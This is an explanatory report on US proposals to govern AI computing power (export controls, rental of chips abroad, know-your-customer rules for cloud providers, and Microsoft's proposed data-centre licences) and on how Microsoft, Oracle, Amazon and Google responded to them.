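# What Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google have said about rules on AI computing power

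## Cloud providers and the rules proposed for AI computing power

A cloud provider rents out computing power from its own data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon (through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Google are four of the largest in the United States, and among the biggest buyers of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021 the US government and members of Congress have proposed a series of rules on who may buy, rent or move those chips. Such rules are known as compute governance, which means controlling AI by controlling access to the chips and data centres it runs on. The four companies have a great deal of money at stake, and they have not all responded in the same way. Their positions can be hard to determine because they comment in different places and sometimes not at all.

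Some cloud customers rent finished software, such as email. Others rent infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning raw computing, storage and networking. An IaaS customer picks a type of machine, pays by the hour or signs a contract for several years, and installs its own software. The provider knows who pays and how much computing the account uses, but often not what the customer is computing. Most disputes over cloud rules concern IaaS, because a developer that wants to train its own model needs raw computing.

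Training a large AI model takes many chips. A developer runs huge amounts of data through the model, measures how wrong its output is, slightly adjusts its billions of internal numbers (its weights), and repeats. One Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use for comparison, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Twenty thousand chips working together would need about five months. They have to exchange results after every adjustment, and a slow connection delays all of them, so developers put the chips in one building or on one campus and join them with very fast cables. Few firms own a cluster of that size, and many of the others rent from a cloud provider.

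Governments focus on chips and data centres because of this concentration. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, whereas chips are physical goods that a handful of companies make, and thousands of them are of little use without a large electricity supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. In a May policy statement, BIS (2025) concluded that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a Biden-era regulation that also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Seven Republican senators objected in April 2025 that such limits would push other countries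 towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

The control also has gaps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with his company's chips into China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that some lawmakers worry that Chinese companies get chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and use chips remotely without possessing them.

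### How US export control works

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items, each with a code and a technical definition. Advanced AI chips are on the list. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad sometimes needs an export licence, which is the government's permission for that transaction. Whether it needs one depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. The regulations also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so US controls still apply to a chip after it reaches its first foreign destination. BIS and other agencies review licence applications and can attach conditions to a licence.

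Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applies. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in a third country. American cloud providers are also exporters when they ship chips to their own data centres abroad.

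### The rental gap

A developer in Beijing could use the internet to rent chips that sit in Malaysia and belong to a Malaysian company or to the local subsidiary of an American one. Because the chips don't move, it is unclear whether anyone has exported anything.

BIS has generally not treated renting out computing power as an export. In January 2009, it issued an advisory opinion on cloud computing that addressed, among other questions, whether the provider counts as an exporter and whether it must ask about a customer's nationality. According to the trade lawyer DeButts (2014), the opinion found that providing computing capacity does not in itself fall under the regulations, as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology, and that the provider is not the exporter if users transfer such items on their own initiative. In a 2014 opinion on software that customers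 use online without downloading it, BIS repeated the reason for its 2009 finding, which was that the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled item to the user.

The 2009 reading of the rules predates the large-scale rental of AI chips. Under that reading, a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip without a US licence may be able to rent one. Representative Josh Gottheimer, introducing a bill on the subject in June 2026, spoke of adversaries "renting what they can't buy" (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar complaint when he opened the December hearing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records him citing reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These were not findings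 of the committee, which Scott said was only beginning to gather facts.

A cloud provider that rents out chips can close a customer's account in minutes and keep records of how much computing the customer used, whereas a smuggled chip is very hard to recover. Whether to treat a rental as an export depends largely on how much weight one gives this difference.

BIS has narrowed the gap through its controls on the supply of chips, but it does not license their rental. Under the May 2025 policy statement, a company may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign IaaS provider in certain cases. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the requirement applies only if the supplier knows that the provider will train AI models for parties headquartered in the countries of concern, and that the models will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. This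 is a demanding test, since the supplier has to know what its customer's customer intends. A rule on licences to send chips to China, which BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the applicant to show that the recipient will screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users from China and seven other places.

The Remote Access Security Act would change that by letting BIS regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Wise and two colleagues at the law firm Crowell & Moring warn that the bill could disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has assumed that providing computing power is not an export.

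### What the proposed rules control

Much of the confusion about who supports "AI chip rules" goes away once one asks what a given rule controls.

Some of the proposed rules would control who can rent computing power. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea from banking, requires a provider to verify who its customers are and sometimes to report what they do. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) in January 2024, to carry out a January 2021 executive order. The Remote Access Security Act and Gottheimer's Cloud Security Act also fall into this group, though the Cloud Security Act would only allow providers to report suspected misuse, not require it.

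The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, controlled how many chips could go to each country. It set almost no limits for 18 close allies (Tier One), capped most of the world (Tier Two) and kept the strictest controls for arms-embargoed states such as China (Tier Three). Under the GAIN AI Act, American chip companies would have had to offer AI chips to US customers before selling them to China. The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism", such as location verification or an on-site audit, to reveal whether someone has diverted an exported chip.

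Two bills are harder to classify this way. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily bar sales of the most advanced chips to China, and it also addresses remote access. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, so it affects cloud providers only indirectly.

These rules would affect a cloud provider in different ways, so there is no reason to expect one company to take the same view of all four. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require it to check its customers. Country limits could restrict what it builds abroad, while a priority rule would put it among the US customers served first. Under a tracking rule, inspectors may want to see the chips it holds.

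| Date and step | Proposal | What it controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, proposal | KYC rule for IaaS providers | Who rents | No final rule known |
| January 2025, publication | AI Diffusion Rule | How many chips go to each country | BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 and does not enforce its new requirements |
| May 2025, early version | Chip Security Act | Where a chip is | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill for 2027; not yet law |
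| 2025, debate in Congress | GAIN AI Act | Who is served first | Absent from the defence bill that became law in December 2025 |
| January 2026, publication | BIS rule on chip licences for China | Who buys, and through them who rents | In force, with case-by-case review |
| January 2026, House vote | Remote Access Security Act | Who rents | No Senate vote known |
| February 2026, draft | Rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports worldwide | Which exports need permission | Commerce withdrew it in March 2026 |
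| June 2026, introduction | Cloud Security Act | Who rents | No vote known |
| July 2026, plan to add it to the Senate defence bill | AI Overwatch Act | Who buys, and who rents | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill for 2027; not yet law |

Some of the AI Diffusion Rule's text remained in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it, although people commonly call the rule rescinded. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule. Two days before that date, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule, and the official in charge told staff not to enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* also describes a promise to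 rescind and replace the rule, with no enforcement in the meantime. Companies therefore never had to comply with its country limits, but as late as May 2026 BIS was still citing a section of the regulations that the rule had rewritten.

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Republic World's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (2026) reported that the draft was meant to be the promised replacement for the old rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government withdrew the draft on 13 March. The government's notice gave no reason.

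The debate has since moved to Congress, particularly to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Members like to attach other measures to it because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) reported that the version that became law in December 2025 left out the GAIN AI Act. The next attempt has gone further. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that by November lawmakers thought the bills even more likely to pass, after news of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese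 intelligence agent.

Scott did not signal his support until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico's reporting. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. The final text was not yet public and could still change. Senators had already cut the proposed ban on top-end chip sales from two years to 18 months.

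### Two meanings of "licence"

A report that a company "supports licensing" could refer to export licences or operating licences. An export licence is permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced chip, to a foreign country or buyer. An operating licence would be permission to run an AI data centre or release a powerful model, at home as well as abroad, much as a power company needs permission to run a nuclear plant. Microsoft has proposed operating licences for AI data centres, but none of the proposals in the table would create them. A company can consistently favour operating licences and object to export limits, because the two restrict different things.

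The distinction is not exact, because an export licence can carry conditions on how the recipient runs its data centre, as the January 2026 rule on China shows. The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of some models' weights, though it exempted openly published models. But a company that installs the same chips in a data centre in Virginia and exports nothing needs no export licence.

### How directly the evidence speaks for a company

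The evidence of the four companies' positions varies in reliability. A formal filing, such as a comment on a proposed rule, is the most direct because the company submits it in its own name and responds to a specific text. A public statement signed by an executive is almost as direct, though the company chooses which parts of the rule to discuss. A policy paper also gives the company's own position, but it often describes a rule the company would like rather than one the government has proposed.

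Press reports of lobbying can reveal what a company says in private, but they rely on sources who may be unnamed or have a side in the dispute. Trade associations write letters on behalf of their whole membership, but an individual member may have disagreed or taken no part. A company's commercial conduct, such as where it builds data centres and to whom it rents them, shows what it stands to gain or lose from a rule, but we can only infer what it wants. Silence is even weaker evidence, since a company may keep quiet because it agrees, does not care, or would rather let an association speak for it.

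## Policy papers: Microsoft's proposal to license AI data centres, and what the others proposed

In spring 2023, the US government had few specific AI rules and was asking companies for ideas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in May that developers of the most capable models should need a licence. Google published a policy agenda on 19 May, and Microsoft published a longer one on 25 May. The two companies agreed on much, but only Microsoft wanted the government to license data centres.

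Microsoft knew it would need such a licence itself. It was OpenAI's main partner and had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI alone to use.

### What Microsoft wanted to license

In *Governing AI*, Brad Smith (2023), Microsoft's vice chair and president, divided AI into three layers: applications, the models behind them, and the data centres that run the models. He thought existing law could mostly deal with applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate when it approves mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision. For the other two layers, Smith wanted new laws and a new government agency to run a licensing system.

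Some of the licences would cover AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, the water supply or city traffic. The government would first decide which systems qualify. Smith suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, run at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm if they failed. An electricity company's customer service chatbot would not qualify. Developers would have to build a "safety brake" into each qualifying system, a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. The companies using these systems would have to test them regularly.

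Such a system would also have to run in a licensed data centre, whose operator would need its own way to intervene if the brake inside the application failed. The blueprint does not explain how this would work. If the computing is balancing an electricity grid, the operator cannot cut it off unless something else takes over at once.

The second kind of licence would cover what Smith called highly capable models, a small group at the frontier of the field. Developers would need permission to develop or deploy one. They would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. Smith was willing to define these models at first by the amount of computing used to train them. He considered this a poor long-term measure, because better algorithms get more out of the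 same computing, and he wanted to replace it soon with a test of what models can do.

Smith argued that a regulator could not effectively enforce rules on models without also regulating the data centres where they run. Operators of those data centres would therefore need a licence too, covering operation rather than export. To get one, they would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that they complied with export controls.

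Licensed operators would also have a continuing duty to protect the models in their buildings from attackers and to share information about threats with developers and the regulator. They could help the government enforce export controls. Smith also raised the possibility of having them report any computing use that looked like a large training run. A cloud provider could do that from its billing records, without reading a customer's data.

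### Knowing the cloud, the customer and the content

Smith adapted a set of duties from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking and called them "KY3C". Under the first, "know your cloud", the developer of a powerful model would have to use a licensed data centre, either its own or a provider's. Much of the data centre licence's effect would come from this duty, because an operator without a licence could not host the most valuable models.

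In sensitive cases, "know your customer" would apply to whichever company deals directly with the customer, which could be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud provider. "Know your content" would require labels on AI-generated video and audio, and has little to do with computing power.

The customer duty resembles the KYC rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, but Commerce wanted to know which foreigners rent raw computing power, while Smith was mainly concerned with who uses a finished model. A company could therefore support Smith's version and still object to the government's. Microsoft commented separately on the government's proposal in 2024.

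Smith acknowledged that he had left many questions open. He did not settle who should collect and keep customer data when several companies are involved, and he proposed no fees, no penalties and no deadline for deciding applications. The paper is also unclear about which data centres would need a licence. One passage applies the requirement to those used for "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, while a chart refers to "training and deployment". The difference matters to a cloud provider because few sites can train a frontier model, while a popular model runs in many data centres in several countries, and these need less specialised equipment.

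### What Smith told the Senate

Smith repeated the proposal on 12 September 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had just released a framework for AI legislation that included licences for high-risk AI and an independent body to oversee them. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith supported that approach and asked the senators to consider licensing cloud infrastructure as well. He conceded that few AI systems controlled anything critical yet, but wanted the rules ready before more did.

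The testimony differs from the May paper in a few details. It makes knowing one's customers part of the data centre licence itself. It drops export compliance from the licence conditions, although Smith still called for "a new generation of export controls" alongside the licences. Developers might have to give notice of large training runs, but the testimony no longer proposes that cloud providers report them, which was one of the more intrusive parts of the plan for a cloud company.

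Smith narrowed the proposal further when senators questioned him. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official transcript, records him calling licences "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked whether the licence would permit training a model, selling access to it or using it. Smith replied that the answer might vary but that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, whereas in May he had written of a licence to "develop or deploy". He compared it to civil aviation, where the regulator certifies a new aircraft before an airline can fly it. He said a developer might have to tell the authorities when a training run began and ended, as an aircraft maker might while building a plane.

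He also connected operating licences to exports. He told the senators that if the government had some doubts about a country but still wanted American technology there, it could let Nvidia export chips for use in a data centre run by a trusted, licensed company. That company would know its customers and rule out certain uses. An operating licence would then help a company get its chips abroad. Blumenthal was worried about the rental gap and said that cloud providers must not become a way around export controls.

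Supporting licences placed no obligation on Microsoft at the time, because no agency existed to issue them. Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was 13, but Smith would not commit to that on the spot. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith answered that he was not asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation, and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

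Microsoft chose the terms of its own blueprint, so the paper does not show what thresholds and penalties the company would accept from a regulator. Smith's testimony is slightly stronger evidence, since he gave it under oath and endorsed a framework that others had written. But that framework, by Blumenthal and Hawley, was an outline that left most of the difficult details for later.

### Google's alternative

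The recommendations on regulation in Google's white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, include no licensing agency and no licence for models or data centres. Kent Walker (2023), the company's president of global affairs, introduced the paper in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*. The white paper would have existing regulators apply their powers to AI within their own sectors. High-risk systems would need documentation and a risk assessment by independent experts from inside or outside the company. Companies that broke the rules would get a reasonable chance to fix the problem before facing penalties.

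The two plans differ most in what they count as risky. Google defined a high-risk system by its intended use, such as one that could seriously harm people or property or cut off essential services. Under that definition, a powerful general-purpose model might not face the extra requirements until someone built it into a medical device or a lending system. Microsoft wanted to license the model itself, on the grounds that even its developers could not fully predict what it would do. Google's plan puts experts in charge of particular uses and leaves everything else alone, which makes sense if those uses are the main danger. But a regulator for banks or hospitals would probably act too late if a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

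In June 2023, Google responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which had asked the public how to make AI developers accountable. The NTIA's questions covered requirements such as audits and licensing. Google favoured a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement. A central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, would advise each sector's regulators. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) contrasts this with Altman's request for a new agency that would license the technology. Google rejected a "Department of AI", arguing that finance and health care raise different problems and already have regulators who understand them.

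The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* notes that NIST lacks the authority of a regulator, which is a weakness in any plan that lets it set the rules. Google would presumably answer that the sector regulators have that authority. But no sector regulator is an obvious choice to supervise a data centre that serves banks, hospitals and AI developers at the same time, and Google did not propose one.

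Microsoft and Google both wanted sector regulators to adapt their rules to AI. Smith quoted Google's white paper with approval on this point, and he told the Senate that he did not want to take drug approvals away from the Food and Drug Administration. Both companies were also open to new export controls, and Google suggested "next-generation" trade controls on certain AI software and on organisations whose support for AI research could threaten global security. They disagreed mainly over whether the models and data centres beneath the applications needed a regulator of their own.

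### Amazon and Oracle

It is much harder to say what Amazon and Oracle thought of a licensing agency. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* covers only the four companies in its title. The NTIA says it received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations or people writing on an organisation's behalf, so Amazon or Oracle could easily have commented without making the headlines.

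Amazon's and Oracle's positions in 2023 are therefore not established, but it would be a mistake to count them as neutral, because a data centre licence would have directly affected both as cloud providers. Amazon had as much reason as Microsoft to care about the conditions, and Oracle perhaps had more reason to worry about the cost because its cloud business was smaller.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

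People most often suspect a company that asks for licences of expecting to get one more easily than its competitors. Security audits, specialist staff and regular contact with a regulator cost roughly the same whether a provider has a hundred customers or a million. If the licence cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a provider with $200 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on the licence, while one with $20 billion would spend a thousandth. Under "know your cloud", a small provider that couldn't afford the licence would lose every customer with a highly capable model.

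The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told the government in 2025 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together already held two-thirds of the global cloud market. Its filing was about concentration in AI generally, but a licence that small providers struggled to obtain would make that concentration worse.

Others objected to the burden on developers. The free-market R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* criticises would-be regulators for treating new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and wanting to put them through a costly certification process before sale. At the September hearing, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, accepted that high-risk uses might need licences, but he wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without huge barriers. He warned against concentrating AI tools in a few powerful firms,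 and said that people who could not create models in the United States would create them elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model, so it had a commercial interest in there being many developers.

Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) noted that Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems were largely closed, had driven much of Washington's discussion of AI. The NTIA's consultations gave competitors such as Google and Meta, which had promoted more open systems, a chance to be heard. A licence is easier to apply to a closed model than to one that anyone can download and change, because a single company controls access to the closed model.

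Smith anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that licensed infrastructure need not belong to a very large cloud provider "such as Microsoft". An electricity company or the developer of an advanced model could build its own and qualify. He expected developers to have several licensed vendors to choose from. He later said at the hearing that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one.

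This deals with who may apply, but it does little about the cost. Smith's examples, a utility running critical infrastructure and a company training advanced models, are both likely to have plenty of money. He offered no lighter conditions for small cloud providers and no help with the expense. But he meant the licences to cover only a small number of models, so a provider that hosted websites or ordinary business software would not need one. The damage to competition would depend on how many models crossed the threshold, and how quickly.

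Smith's wish to move from a threshold based on computing power to one based on capability weakens his reply on that point. A computing threshold applies mostly to rich developers, since nobody else can afford the chips. At the hearing, he imagined a university researcher who builds an open model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create a dangerous virus. He thought such a model would need safety controls too, and said Microsoft was trying to build them into its data centres so that open models could run there safely. That may be a sensible precaution, but it would also steer a small developer towards renting from a company like Microsoft.

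### Whether Microsoft still wanted licences in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft published a British version of the blueprint around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. This version, also called *Governing AI*, had its own chapter on a five-point plan.

In early 2025, President Trump's administration asked for comments on a new AI Action Plan. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Google wanted the government to regulate AI applications according to risk, under existing regulations rather than a new set of laws. Google also asked for federal rules to override state laws on AI. This was close to its 2023 position, with more emphasis on preventing new regulation.

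Axios reported that Microsoft's requests included investment in AI infrastructure, training in AI skills and access to data. These requests are compatible with a licensing system, and a short news summary cannot show whether Microsoft had abandoned the idea or put other things first for an administration that wanted fewer rules. Smith's paper and testimony clearly show that Microsoft supported operating licences in 2023, but it is unclear whether it still did in 2025 or 2026.

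## Formal filings on rules for foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the government when one of them trains a large AI model. AWS and Microsoft, which had suggested its own know-your-customer (KYC) duties in 2023, both filed comments asking for changes. It is unclear whether Google or Oracle filed comments in 2024 or in an earlier round in 2021, so the best evidence of their positions comes from trade associations.

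### What the rule would have required

The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have carried out two executive orders. In the first, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify their foreign customers, to address hackers abroad who rent American servers. President Biden's order of October 2023 extended those checks to the customers of foreign resellers and added the reports on AI models.

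In September 2021, the Department of Commerce (2021) first asked the public how to carry out Trump's order, and received 21 comments. The full proposal had received 522 by the time its comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

The proposal would require each provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet protocol (IP) addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. The provider could choose how to verify these details, as long as it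 formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify the programme to the Commerce Department every year.

The rule defined IaaS broadly enough to include free trials and services that speed up web page delivery, but it did not treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries as US providers. If a provider's Malaysian subsidiary rented out its own chips in Malaysia, the customer checks and AI reports probably would not apply, although this is one of the situations that worry people about the rental gap.

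Resellers buy computing from a provider and rent it to their own customers. An American reseller would count as a provider, though it could adopt the identification programme of the company it bought from. An American provider that sold through a foreign reseller would have to make sure that the reseller verified its customers, and give the Commerce Department a copy of the reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

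A provider could be exempt from the identification duties if the commerce secretary approved its abuse-deterrence programme. The provider would have to look for "red flags", such as a suspicious identity document or strange account activity, and respond by contacting the customer or by monitoring or closing the account. The secretary would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and worked with other providers to detect hackers. The secretary could revoke the exemption at any time, and an exempt provider would still have to file the reports on AI training.

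If the Commerce Department found that a foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, used American cloud services for hacking, it could also go beyond identity checks and restrict or ban their accounts for up to a year, and then extend the measure.

### From sign-up to training run

Suppose that Vesterlund, an invented Danish company, develops language models. One founder owns 45%, the other 35%, and the staff hold the rest. When Vesterlund applies for an account with an American provider, it has to give its own details and name both founders as beneficial owners. The provider might check an extract from the Danish company register and the founders' passports. The provider has to set out in its programme whether it will refuse the account, restrict it or watch it more closely if it can't confirm the identities of the company and its founders.

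The rule covered every customer that was not a US person, so Denmark's close alliance with the United States makes no difference. Vesterlund then spends a year on small experiments. It may have to tell the provider about any new beneficial owner, and the provider has to check from time to time that its information is still accurate.

Vesterlund next signs a contract to use 20,000 H100 chips for five months, enough for about 10²⁶ operations. BIS had not yet decided which models would count as large, so this example assumes that it adopted that figure from Biden's order and that the model met the rest of the definition. The provider has 15 days to send the Commerce Department a report. It can fill in Vesterlund's identity, the start and end dates, the type of chip and an estimate of the number of operations. It probably has to ask Vesterlund for the rest, which includes how the company protects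 its model's weights and whether anyone gained unauthorised access to them in the past four years.

If Vesterlund rented the chips through a Danish reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to report to the American provider. The provider would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

The maximum civil fine for breaking the rule was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, Vesterlund's contract would be worth about $140 million, so a provider that failed to report it could face a fine of about $280 million. A person who broke the rule wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

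A provider could have to report a transaction even if nobody had agreed on a training run, because the duty applied to any transaction that "could result" in one. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of an American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing services. The American company would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a large model covered by the rule.

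### What the companies and their associations asked for

AWS argued that the rule would not work and would detract from the government's national security aims, according to *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024). The company said that customers might move to foreign cloud providers or to less secure computers on their own premises, and that providers would have to divert resources from more effective work against hackers. AWS also urged the Commerce Department to clarify the proposal.

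Microsoft focused on how much data the rule would require. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep only the most useful ones. That is consistent with its 2023 blueprint, which favoured customer checks in sensitive cases. The two companies may have held similar positions, since both called parts of the proposal ineffective, but Microsoft more clearly asked for a smaller version of the rule.

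The nearest substitute for a comment from Oracle is the one from BSA (2024), an association of software companies. BSA listed 39 members, including Oracle and Microsoft but not Amazon or Google. Most, such as Adobe and Zoom, are better known for finished software than for computing power. One of BSA's main requests was for the rule to explicitly exclude software and platform services, which would help those members at least as much as Oracle's cloud business. Oracle may have agreed with the whole comment or cared about only a few of its points.

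Google's views are also uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) did not list its members in its comment, but it cited a Google blog post about an award to Google Cloud as evidence that its members were leaders in cloud security, which implies that Google was a member. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) said that its nearly 400 members included cloud providers but did not name any. SIIA and AWS both warned that foreign customers might move to "less secure on-premises infrastructure". The two may have shared a draft or a list of arguments, but the overlap does not show who wrote the phrase first.

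| Association | Which of the four companies it represents | Request on customer identification | Request on AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Microsoft and Oracle | Narrow it, and keep records for at most 90 days | Limit them to a large amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations, and have customers report for themselves |
| CCIA | Google, judging by the comment | Rely mainly on abuse deterrence instead | No detailed alternative, but a warning that they would damage public trust |
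| SIIA | None named | No simple fix, since hackers would evade it | Put them in a separate rule, and exclude fine-tuning |

CCIA (2024), SIIA and nine other associations objected to the rule in a joint letter to the commerce secretary. The signatories included groups that represent Japanese electronics companies and German industry, which gives some support to AWS's claim that foreign customers would dislike the rule. The associations wanted Commerce to emphasise deterring abuse, deal with AI reports in a separate rule and consider requiring those reports only for countries of concern. BSA, which did not sign the letter, also wanted two rules.

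### Would identity checks stop hackers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security said foreign hackers had used American cloud services to steal data and intellectual property, spy, and threaten critical infrastructure such as power or water systems. A hacker can rent a server, use it in an attack and move to another before investigators catch up. If the hacker rents from a foreign reseller that keeps no record of its customers, the American provider may not be able to identify the hacker, even under a court order. CCIA and SIIA said they supported the government's effort to stop such abuse.

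They doubted that identity checks would help. CCIA said that hackers could use stolen identities or hide their location, and that demand for stolen identities might grow. It also cited Volt Typhoon, an alleged Chinese hacking group that hid its attacks by using routers and security cameras it had taken over. Checking new cloud customers would not prevent that. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in 2023 that verification was unlikely to reduce abuse, and had recommended abuse deterrence.

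The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, took a similar view in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024). It expected identity checks to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers, who might pose as Americans and so attract less scrutiny than before. It wanted abuse deterrence to be the normal route, with identity checks as the fallback. But the institute had a link to the industry side, because it was studying abuse deterrence with the Cyber Threat Alliance, which signed the joint letter.

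Few providers could count on getting the rule's abuse-deterrence exemption, because the Commerce Department set no deadline for its decisions and did not clearly state the standard for approval. A provider whose exemption was revoked would immediately be breaking the rule unless it already had an identification programme in place. BSA, CCIA and the Institute for Security and Technology asked for a fairer process. BSA suggested that a provider with a recognised cybersecurity certificate should qualify without applying.

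The plan also had supporters. In the 2021 round, commenters generally favoured verifying all new customers, and some opposed any exemption, saying this would defeat the purpose. Two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later called customer identification "an important and appropriate first step" (Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2024). They accepted that it would not prevent every misuse, but thought it could deter some malicious customers and help providers identify others. They wanted the government to introduce the requirement and revise it as providers reported problems.

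The argument that hackers would evade the rule is much stronger for small accounts than for large ones. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon and can pay with a stolen card, while a company that wants 20,000 chips for five months has to negotiate a contract and find more than $100 million. It could still set up a front company, or divide the work among several providers, as Feldgoise and Dohmen noted, but it can't easily do either without leaving bank records and contracts. So identity checks would probably have been more useful for controlling AI training than for stopping ordinary hacking.

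AWS's warning about foreign competitors also applies more to ordinary businesses than to developers of very large models. A business with a modest website can choose from many providers and may well avoid one that asks for its owners' details. A developer of very large models has fewer alternatives because few companies own enough advanced chips. But most customers covered by the rule would have been ordinary businesses, and AWS had good reason to worry about losing them.

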